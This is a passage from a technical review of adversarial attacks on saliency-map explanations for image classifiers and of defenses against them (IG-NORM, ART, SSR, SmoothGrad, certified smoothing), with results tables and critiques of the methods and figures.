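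On ImageNet, the average correlations over 20 pictures were higher, at 0.16 for gradient times input and 0.19 for IG. These maps may be more stable, but the search also becomes harder as the number of pixels grows, because a random change is less likely to help. Running a search that uses derivatives on the same pictures would separate the two explanations. Huang and colleagues compare their algorithm only with random sampling, so their results don't show how much weaker an attack is without access to the weights.

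The search can also attack explanations that have no useful derivative. LIME, for example, hides groups of pixels, records how the model's output changes and fits a simple model to the results. The worst-case correlation for LIME was below 0.001 on all three datasets, but much of this drop came from the step that divides the picture into groups. When Huang and colleagues kept the groups fixed, the correlation rose to 0.36 on MNIST and 0.35 on CelebA, though it stayed below 0.001 on CIFAR-10. Producing 1,000 LIME explanations for CelebA took 740 seconds, so a full search on one picture would take more than four days.

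### Borrowing features from the runner-up class

*eXIAA* avoids both the derivatives and the long search. It builds the perturbation in three steps.

1. Classify the original picture and note the class with the second-highest probability. From a collection of pictures of that class, take the one that the model assigns to it with the most confidence. For a picture of a dog with "cat" as the runner-up, this would be the most convincing cat.
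2. Compute the saliency map of the second picture, using the method under attack, and select a fraction $k$ of its positively scored features, starting with the highest.
3. At those positions, mix the two pictures:

$$\hat x_j = (1-\alpha)\,x_j + \alpha\,\bar x_j$$

Here $x$ is the original and $\bar x$ is the second picture. All other values stay the same. If the two pictures differ by 100 gray levels at some position and $\alpha$ is 0.03, the value there changes by 3.

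The idea is that the strongest evidence for the runner-up class, which the model finds most plausible after the correct one, will draw importance away from the original features. In a test on CIFAR-10, pictures from the runner-up class changed the maps at least as much as pictures from the other classes did on average, which supports the choice of class.

The main experiment attacked ImageNet pictures on the convolutional ResNet-18 and the transformer ViT-B/16, with $\alpha$ from 0.03 to 0.15 and $k$ from 1% to 80%. Only $\alpha=0.03$ is certain to stay within the original budget of 8. The table shows results for $\alpha=0.03$ and $k=10\%$. The first number in each cell is the change in the map, as a percentage of the original map's total absolute score. The number in brackets is the average change in the predicted probability, in percentage points. The last column shows the noise setting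 at $\alpha=0.09$ that changes the probability by about as much as the attack does.

| Network and method | Attack, α = 0.03 | Gaussian noise, same settings | Gaussian noise, similar effect on probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, simple gradient | 49% (1.1) | 40% (0.4) | 53% (1.0) |
| ResNet-18, IG | 41% (1.0) | 39% (0.4) | 55% (1.0) |
| ResNet-18, DeepLIFT SHAP | 38% (1.1) | 35% (0.4) | 50% (1.0) |
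| ViT-B/16, simple gradient | 50% (0.8) | 24% (0.2) | 52% (0.8) |
| ViT-B/16, IG | 38% (1.1) | 13% (0.2) | 46% (1.1) |
| ViT-B/16, DeepLIFT SHAP | 72% (1.1) | 32% (0.2) | 86% (1.1) |

With the same settings, the attack clearly beats noise on the transformer but only narrowly on ResNet-18 for IG and DeepLIFT SHAP. When $k$ is 1%, noise changes those two maps more than the attack does. In all six rows, noise changes the map more when it is made strong enough to disturb the prediction about as much as the attack does. At this setting, the advantage of *eXIAA* therefore depends on comparing perturbations by $\alpha$ and $k$ rather than by their effect on the prediction.

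The stronger noise may be easier to see, which would still favor the attack. The paper measures visibility with the structural similarity index, which compares brightness, contrast and local structure and equals 1 for identical pictures. Similarity to the original stayed high, but the attack lowered it slightly more than noise with the same settings. The paper chose values of $\alpha$ that range from unnoticeable to quite visible. At $\alpha=0.15$ and $k=80\%$, the DeepLIFT SHAP maps on the transformer changed by 189%, but a pixel could change by up to 38 gray levels and the predicted probability changed by 13 percentage points on average.

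The percentages also don't measure how far the ranking changed. They are based on raw scores instead of shares of a total, so halving every score would leave the ranking the same but count as a 50% change, which is about the size of most changes at $\alpha=0.03$. Top-k intersection or rank correlation on the same pictures would show how much of the change is reordering and allow a comparison with the attacks that use the weights.

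## How well training and smoothing hold up against the attack

Developers can defend saliency maps by retraining the network so that small perturbations change its maps less. They can also average each map over many altered copies of the picture, without changing the network. Some researchers have tried to calculate how much any perturbation up to a given size could change a map.

### Training on the worst perturbation found

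In *Robust Attribution Regularization*, Chen and colleagues put a search for damaging perturbations inside the training loop. Their IG-NORM loss is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\ell(x,y;\theta) + \lambda \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|\mathrm{IG}^{\ell_y}(x,x')\big\|_1\Big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\ell$ is the usual training loss for the correct label $y$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The IG term runs from the original picture $x$ to the perturbed picture $x'$, not from a black reference, and it explains the loss instead of the class score. It gives each pixel a part of the change in loss between the two pictures, and the penalty adds up the absolute sizes of those parts. For each training picture, the program first searches for the $x'$ with the largest penalty, then keeps that picture fixed and adjusts the weights.

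Adversarial training, the standard defense against attacks that change the label, trains the network on pictures perturbed to raise its loss. Chen and colleagues show that it is the same objective with a plain sum of the IG scores in place of the sum of their absolute values. By completeness, the plain sum is $\ell(x')-\ell(x)$, so with $\lambda=1$ the bracket reduces to the largest loss within the budget. But positive and negative scores can cancel in this sum, so the loss may change little even when individual scores are large.

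Applying both penalties to the two-unit network's class score shows how much this matters. At a budget of 0.002, the perturbation that swaps the two groups of features contributes −0.160 through the first group and +0.151 through the second. These contributions sum to only −0.008 (after rounding), while their absolute sizes add up to 0.311. Raising every feature gives 0.331 on both measures, although it leaves the ranking intact. Using absolute sizes therefore detects the swap, but still gives a slightly higher value for the harmless perturbation.

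A second loss, IG-SUM-NORM, combines the two ideas by maximizing $\ell(x',y;\theta)+\beta\,\|\mathrm{IG}^{\ell_y}(x,x')\|_1$ during the search.

Neither penalty measures exactly the change a viewer would see in the map. *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness*, which builds on this work, treats IG from $x$ to $x'$ as the difference between the two pictures' ordinary IG maps. The two have the same total but can differ at individual pixels. For example, suppose the score is $S=x_1x_2$, the reference is black, and the picture moves from (1, 1) to (2, 1). The ordinary map changes from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 1), so both pixels gain 0.5. IG from the first picture to the second is (1, 0), because only the first pixel moved.

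The optimization was also incomplete. When training stopped on MNIST, the ordinary loss was typically about 1, while the IG term was still between 10 and 20. Chen and colleagues suspect that unstable second derivatives and an unsuitable architecture were responsible.

### Making the gradient resemble the picture

Singh and colleagues start from an inequality for the gradient $g(x)$ of the correct class's score:

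$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\| \le 2\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\|g(x+\delta)-(x+\delta)\| + \varepsilon$$

If the gradient looks like the picture at every point nearby, and the nearby pictures look like one another, then their gradients must be alike too. The method, called ART, therefore trains the network to produce gradients that resemble its input. With $d(g,x)=1-\cos(g,x)$, its extra loss is

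$$L_{\text{attr}} = \log\Big(1+\exp\big(d(g^{y}(x),x)-d(g^{i^*}(x),x)\big)\Big)$$

where $i^*$ is the highest-scoring wrong class. Three small steps look for the perturbation that raises this loss, and the network then trains on the perturbed picture.

The loss only partly follows the inequality. The inequality depends on the length of the gradient, which cosine similarity ignores. The loss also falls when the wrong class's gradient looks less like the picture, a term that isn't in the inequality. *Enhanced Regularizers* also objects that, in practice, if the object is darker than its surroundings, making the gradient resemble the picture shifts importance toward the background.

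### Concentrating the map and weighting the changes

*Enhanced Regularizers* adds two penalties to adversarial training. The first turns the IG scores of the true class and of its closest rival into distributions over pixels, $P_{\text{true}}$ and $P_{\text{rival}}$, and compares each with the uniform distribution $U$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,P_{\text{rival}}) - \mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,P_{\text{true}})$$

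The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and grows as they differ. Minimizing this expression spreads the rival's map evenly over the picture and concentrates the true class's map on a few pixels.

The second penalty depends on a pixel's original score $A_i$ and its change $\Delta A_i$. A change toward the opposite sign is penalized by $|\Delta A_i|$, while a change that strengthens the score is penalized by $|A_i\,\Delta A_i|$. This weighting is meant to protect the pixels that mattered most at the start, but it puts only a small penalty on large increases in pixels that started with low scores. A pixel that rises from 0.40 to 0.50 adds 0.04 to the penalty, while one that rises from 0.01 to 0.50 adds only about 0.005, even though the second change affects the ranking far more.

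Either penalty alone achieves most of the improvement. On Fashion-MNIST, 78.8% of the leading pixels survived the attack with only the first penalty, 79.1% with only the second, and 81.5% with both. Training took at most 20–25% longer than with the method of Chen and colleagues.

### Results under the top-k attack

The table gives results for IG maps on small networks. Each cell contains the top-k intersection, Kendall's τ and, in brackets, the accuracy on unperturbed pictures. The budgets differ between datasets, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

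| Pictures | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | IG-NORM | IG-SUM-NORM | *Enhanced Regularizers* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 46.6%, 0.18 (99.2%) | 62.6%, 0.24 (98.4%) | 71.4%, 0.28 (98.7%) | 72.5%, 0.31 (98.3%) | 81.0%, 0.35 (98.4%) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 39.0%, 0.46 (90.9%) | 46.1%, 0.63 (85.7%) | 59.2%, 0.62 (85.1%) | 72.1%, 0.67 (85.4%) | 81.5%, 0.72 (85.5%) |
| GTSRB | 54.2%, 0.68 (98.6%) | 68.9%, 0.75 (97.6%) | 74.8%, 0.76 (97.0%) | 74.0%, 0.77 (95.7%) | 77.2%, 0.79 (97.6%) |
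| Flower | 8.1%, 0.50 (86.8%) | 55.9%, 0.78 (83.8%) | 64.7%, 0.76 (85.3%) | 66.3%, 0.80 (82.4%) | 69.5%, 0.81 (83.1%) |

Adversarial training, which does not use the saliency map, produces much of the gain on flowers, raising the overlap from 8% to 56%. On Fashion-MNIST it adds only 7 points, and the penalties on the map add another 35. All the defended networks lose about 5 points of accuracy on Fashion-MNIST and less than 1 point on MNIST.

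On MNIST, τ stays low even for the best defense. A likely reason is that most of a digit picture is black. With a black reference, IG gives each black pixel a score of exactly zero, so an attack that lightens these pixels can rank them in any order.

The smaller differences on flowers deserve little weight. The accuracies are consistent with a test set of 136 pictures, where each picture accounts for 0.7 points of accuracy. If the overlap varies between pictures with a standard deviation of 15 points, each average has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and the difference between 69.5% and 66.3% could be due to chance. It is also unclear whether the table contains averages or medians. *Enhanced Regularizers* calls the values in its first rows medians, but copies them from Chen and colleagues, who call them averages.

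Singh and colleagues tested larger networks of the Wide ResNet family, and *Enhanced Regularizers* repeated two of their tests:

| Pictures | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | ART | *Enhanced Regularizers* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40.3%, 0.49 (95.3%) | 69.0%, 0.72 (87.3%) | 92.9%, 0.92 (89.8%) | – |
| SVHN | 60.4%, 0.57 (95.7%) | 39.7%, 0.56 (92.8%) | 61.4%, 0.73 (95.5%) | – |
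| GTSRB | 68.7%, 0.76 (99.4%) | 86.1%, 0.88 (98.4%) | 92.0%, 0.89 (98.5%) | 92.1%, 0.95 (98.4%) |
| Flower | 38.2%, 0.56 (93.9%) | 80.8%, 0.84 (92.6%) | 79.8%, 0.85 (93.2%) | 95.5%, 0.98 (90.3%) |

ART's result on CIFAR-10 is impressive, and it loses less accuracy than adversarial training, but its results on other datasets are mixed. On SVHN's house numbers, ART barely improves the overlap, while adversarial training reduces it by a third. On flowers, plain adversarial training keeps slightly more of the leading pixels than ART.

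The results on the flower pictures also show that stable maps don't guarantee stable labels. The adversarially trained network and the ART network had about equally stable maps, but under an attack on the label, the first kept 70% accuracy and the second 33%.

Architecture matters almost as much as the defenses. With ordinary training, 8% of the top-ranked pixels in flower images stay top-ranked under attack on the small network, and 38% do on the large one. The table by Singh and colleagues compares ART on the large network with published IG-NORM and IG-SUM-NORM results from the small one, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

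Singh and colleagues also attacked simple gradient maps on CIFAR-10. The ordinarily trained network's maps kept only 13.7% of their leading pixels, little more than unrelated maps would share, while the ART network's maps kept 76%. ART therefore protects simple gradient maps too, though less than it protects IG maps.

### Whether the attack was strong enough

These tests ran the attack on each trained network with full knowledge of its weights. This is a reasonable first test, but the attack wasn't designed around the defense. Training can flatten the objective that the attacker climbs without removing the damaging perturbations, an effect known as gradient masking. The top-k attack then fails because its derivatives don't guide it to those perturbations, and the map looks more stable than it is.

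Singh and colleagues checked for gradient masking by running longer attacks and a derivative-free attack. ART's accuracy hardly fell when they raised the number of steps from 40 to 500, and the derivative-free attack was weaker than the gradient-based ones. But all of these attacks tried to change the label, so they provide little evidence about whether a better search could change the saliency map.

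One of their other experiments suggests that it could. They attacked IG maps on CIFAR-10 with a targeted attack, which steers each map toward the map of another picture. The ART network's maps kept 71% of their leading pixels, compared with 93% under the top-k attack, and the adversarially trained network's maps kept 32%, compared with 69%. The two attacks may have had different budgets, so the comparison is only suggestive. If the budgets were equal, the top-k attack failed to find perturbations that displaced far more of the leading pixels.

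In 2023, Wang and Kong retested several of the defenses under one protocol, a top-k attack with 200 steps. Their comparison includes TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, with and without their own cosine penalty. The table shows Kendall's τ for IG maps. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the budgets are about 13 gray levels for the first two datasets and 26 for CIFAR-10.

| Training | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
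|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.56 |
| IG-NORM | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| ART | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| Pearson loss from *FAR* | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| TRADES | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| TRADES with cosine penalty | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

Several of the earlier advantages shrink or disappear. IG-NORM does slightly worse than adversarial training on MNIST, and ART does no better on CIFAR-10 than TRADES, which was designed to protect labels. The cosine penalty does best on every dataset, but its designers ran the test, and on CIFAR-10 it adds almost nothing to TRADES.

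### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad replaces the gradient at one picture with its average over many copies that contain normally distributed noise. Wang and colleagues note that the result is the exact gradient of a blurred version of the network's score, and that blurring limits curvature. If the score never exceeds $F$ in absolute value and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, then for any two pictures

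$$\|\bar g(x)-\bar g(x')\|_2 \le \frac{2F}{\sigma^2}\,\|x-x'\|_2$$

where $\bar g$ is the averaged gradient. Doubling the noise cuts the limit to a quarter.

The limit explains why averaging should help, but it is far too loose to guarantee anything at the attack's budgets. A blurred score can't have a gradient longer than about $0.8F/\sigma$, so two averaged gradients can't differ by more than about $1.6F/\sigma$. The limit improves on this only if the perturbation is shorter than about $0.8\sigma$. For ImageNet, Wang and colleagues used noise of up to 51 gray levels, which puts the threshold at a length of 41 at most. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 picture, that is about 0.1 gray level each, while the attack's budgets range from 2 to 16 gray levels.

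The measured benefit is clearer. Wang and colleagues included SmoothGrad and Uniform Gradient among the methods they tested on ImageNet with ResNet-50. Uniform Gradient averages over uniform noise instead of normal noise. The averages below are for the top-k attack, and each is the area under a method's curve divided by three, the number of times ε doubles from 2 to 16.

| Measure | Gradient times input | IG | SmoothGrad | Uniform Gradient |
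|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1,000 intersection | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Spearman's ρ | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Displacement of the center | 7.5 | 4.7 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Cosine distance | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

Averaging roughly doubles the overlap and needs no retraining, so it doesn't reduce accuracy. But each map takes about 50 times as much computation, because Wang and colleagues averaged over 50 copies.

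The attack was adapted to this defense by targeting the averaged maps directly, but it ran for only 50 steps and used noisy derivatives. A longer search with more random copies of the picture might do more damage. But two averages over different random copies of the same picture also differ a little, so some of the lost overlap may come from this randomness rather than the attack.

The CIFAR-10 results for Uniform Gradient are harder to believe. About 98% of the top 20 pixels stayed in the top 20, yet the center of the map moved slightly further than it did for the plain gradient. The printed formula for top-k intersection describes the share of importance that the original top pixels keep, not the number of them that stay in the top k, so it's unclear what the overlap figures measure.

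Averaging may also make maps less faithful, although the comparison by Kiourti and colleagues that suggests this was not quite fair to SmoothGrad.

### Penalizing curvature during training

Wang and colleagues turn their eigenvalue limit on the change in the gradient into a defense, Smooth Surface Regularization (SSR), which adds the largest eigenvalue of a Hessian to the training loss:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(x,y;\theta)+\beta s\,\lambda_{\max}(\tilde H_x)\big]$$

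The constants $\beta$ and $s$ set the strength and scale of the penalty. The matrix $\tilde H_x$ is the Hessian of the training loss, which has a closed form for ReLU networks. It has the same nonzero eigenvalues as a much smaller matrix with one row per class, so CIFAR-10 needs a 10 × 10 matrix instead of one with 3,072 rows. The method avoids the perturbation search that makes IG-NORM slow.

However, this Hessian becomes small whenever the network is very confident, even if a slight change to the input would activate a neuron and change the map. The penalty can therefore fall without making the map harder to attack, so the case for SSR depends on its measured results.

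Wang and colleagues compared the defenses using a ResNet-20 and 500 CIFAR-10 pictures. The table shows their areas for IG maps under the top-k attack, converted as before.

| Training | Top-20 intersection | Cosine distance | Training accuracy | Hours per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.28 | 0.20 | – | – |
| SSR | 0.35 | 0.12 | 81.2% | 0.18 |
| Adversarial training | 0.34 | 0.12 | 82.9% | 0.24 |
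| IG-NORM | 0.66 | 0.02 | 49.5% | 0.44 |

IG-NORM produced by far the most stable maps, but they are of little use because the network misclassified half of its training images. This was the best of several attempts, since the result depended heavily on the initial weights.

SSR matched adversarial training with three-quarters of the computation. But the adversarial training was mild. Its perturbations had a total length of 0.25 on a 0–1 scale, or about 1 gray level per value, while the attack used 2 to 16 gray levels.

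### A calculated limit on the worst case

Experiments can show only that one particular search failed. The 2023 paper by Wang and Kong instead estimates the most that any perturbation could do. If the map changes linearly near the picture, then for every perturbation with $\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon$,

$$\|R(x+\delta)-R(x)\|_2\le \xi_{\max}\,\varepsilon$$

where $R$ is here the map before normalization and $\xi_{\max}$ is the largest singular value of $J$, the matrix of the map's derivatives with respect to the pixels. For the simple gradient, $J$ is the Hessian. If the budget caps each pixel separately, as in the original attack, the limit is $\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}|P_{ij}|}$ with $P=JJ^\top$.

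Wang and Kong show why requiring the label to stay the same doesn't lower the limit under the Euclidean budget. The worst perturbation $\delta$ and its opposite $-\delta$ change the map by the same amount. In the linear approximation, if $\delta$ raises a rival class relative to the predicted one, $-\delta$ lowers it. So at least one of the two keeps the predicted class ahead of the runner-up, the only rival the calculation considers.

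The limit depends on the assumption of linearity. In tests with Euclidean budgets of 0.05 and 0.1, up to 6.2% of the perturbed maps on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST fell outside the limit, as did up to 0.4% on CIFAR-10. These budgets are small; on CIFAR-10, a length of 0.1 corresponds to about half a gray level per value. The perturbations also came from an attack designed to change labels, so an attack aimed at the map might have broken the limit more often.

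Wang and Kong correct the violations by multiplying the limit by a factor that they measure for each picture, using the actual change along the direction that is worst under the linear approximation. No perturbed map fell outside the corrected limit. But another direction could be worse than the one they measured, so the corrected limit is a well-tested estimate and not a guarantee.

Under the per-pixel budget, no map exceeded the limit even without the factor. On CIFAR-10, at about 26 gray levels, the calculated limit on the angle between the old and new maps averaged between 35° and 45° for the six training methods, and the attack reached 22° to 31° on average. At an angle of 35°, a cosine of 0.82, the ranking can still change considerably.

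### The certificate for uniformly smoothed maps

In 2024, Wang and Kong set out to prove a limit that needs no assumption about linearity. They average the map over every point within a Euclidean distance $r$ of the picture and call the result $h(x)$. When an attacker moves the picture by $\delta$, the ball of points moves with it. The points that lie in both balls contribute equally to both averages, so only the rest can change the map. If no map is longer than $M$, the change has a length of at most

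$$a = M\,\frac{V_U}{V_S}$$

where $V_S$ is the volume of one ball and $V_U$ is the volume that belongs to only one of the two. For all perturbations with $\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon$, the theorem then states that

$$\cos\big(h(x),h(x+\delta)\big)\ge \frac{\|h(x)\|_2}{\sqrt{\|h(x)\|_2^2+a^2}}$$

The last step appears to be wrong. The right-hand side is the cosine when the change is perpendicular to $h(x)$, but a change of the same length that also shortens $h(x)$ can turn it further. For example, if $h(x)=(1,0)$ and $a=0.5$, the formula gives a lower bound of 0.894, but adding $(-0.25, 0.433)$ gives a cosine of 0.866.

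The formula's lower bound on the cosine is also always positive, which can't be right. If the score is $S=-M|x_1|$, with the original picture at $x_1=-r$ and the perturbed one at $x_1=r$, the first coordinate of the gradient is $+M$ throughout the first ball and $-M$ throughout the second. The averaged maps then have a cosine of −1, but the formula gives a lower bound of 0.45.

The cosine formula from the authors' 2023 paper, $\sqrt{1-a^2/\|h(x)\|_2^2}$, can repair the argument, but it applies only if $a$ is smaller than $\|h(x)\|_2$. The corrected certificate covers very little because $M$ is at least as large as $\|h(x)\|_2$, so the two balls must share more than half of their volume. In $d$ dimensions, this requires $\varepsilon$ below about $1.35\,r/\sqrt d$.

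In one illustration, Wang and Kong use a radius of about 0.35 for pixel values from 0 to 1. For a color picture of 224 × 224 pixels, the guarantee would then cover only perturbations with a total length of up to 0.3 gray level, which is less than changing a single value by one level. To cover a perturbation of 8 levels everywhere, the radius would have to be nine times the distance between an all-black and an all-white picture.

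Uniform smoothing can still help without a certificate. In a test with Euclidean perturbations, it raised the top-k intersection of IG maps on an ordinarily trained network from 0.47 to 0.53, and τ from 0.17 to 0.38. On networks that already had a defense, it did little or made things worse. The top-k intersection fell from 0.71 to 0.67 with IG-NORM and from 0.68 to 0.65 with TRADES, so the benefits of training and smoothing are not additive.

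### Larger datasets and newer networks

Almost all the evidence for retraining comes from small images and small datasets. In 2024, Kamath and colleagues reported that adversarial training makes maps more stable on smaller datasets but that this advantage disappears on larger ones. The drop on SVHN shows that the advantage doesn't hold for all small images either.

The more specialized training methods have produced little evidence against this finding, because the computation they need grows with the size of the images and the network. When Wang and Kong extended their calculations to ImageNet, they used networks without a saliency-map defense, explaining that the existing training methods didn't scale. For networks like the SqueezeNet used in the original attack, the best direct evidence therefore favors smoothing, which Wang and colleagues tested on a pretrained ResNet-50.

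*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* noted in 2026 that the stability of maps depends heavily on ordinary training choices such as the learning rate. A defended network usually differs from its undefended counterpart in some of these choices, so part of its advantage may come from them rather than from the penalty on the map. To separate these effects, researchers would need to tune the undefended network for stable maps as carefully as the defended one, then attack both with a search that adapts to each.
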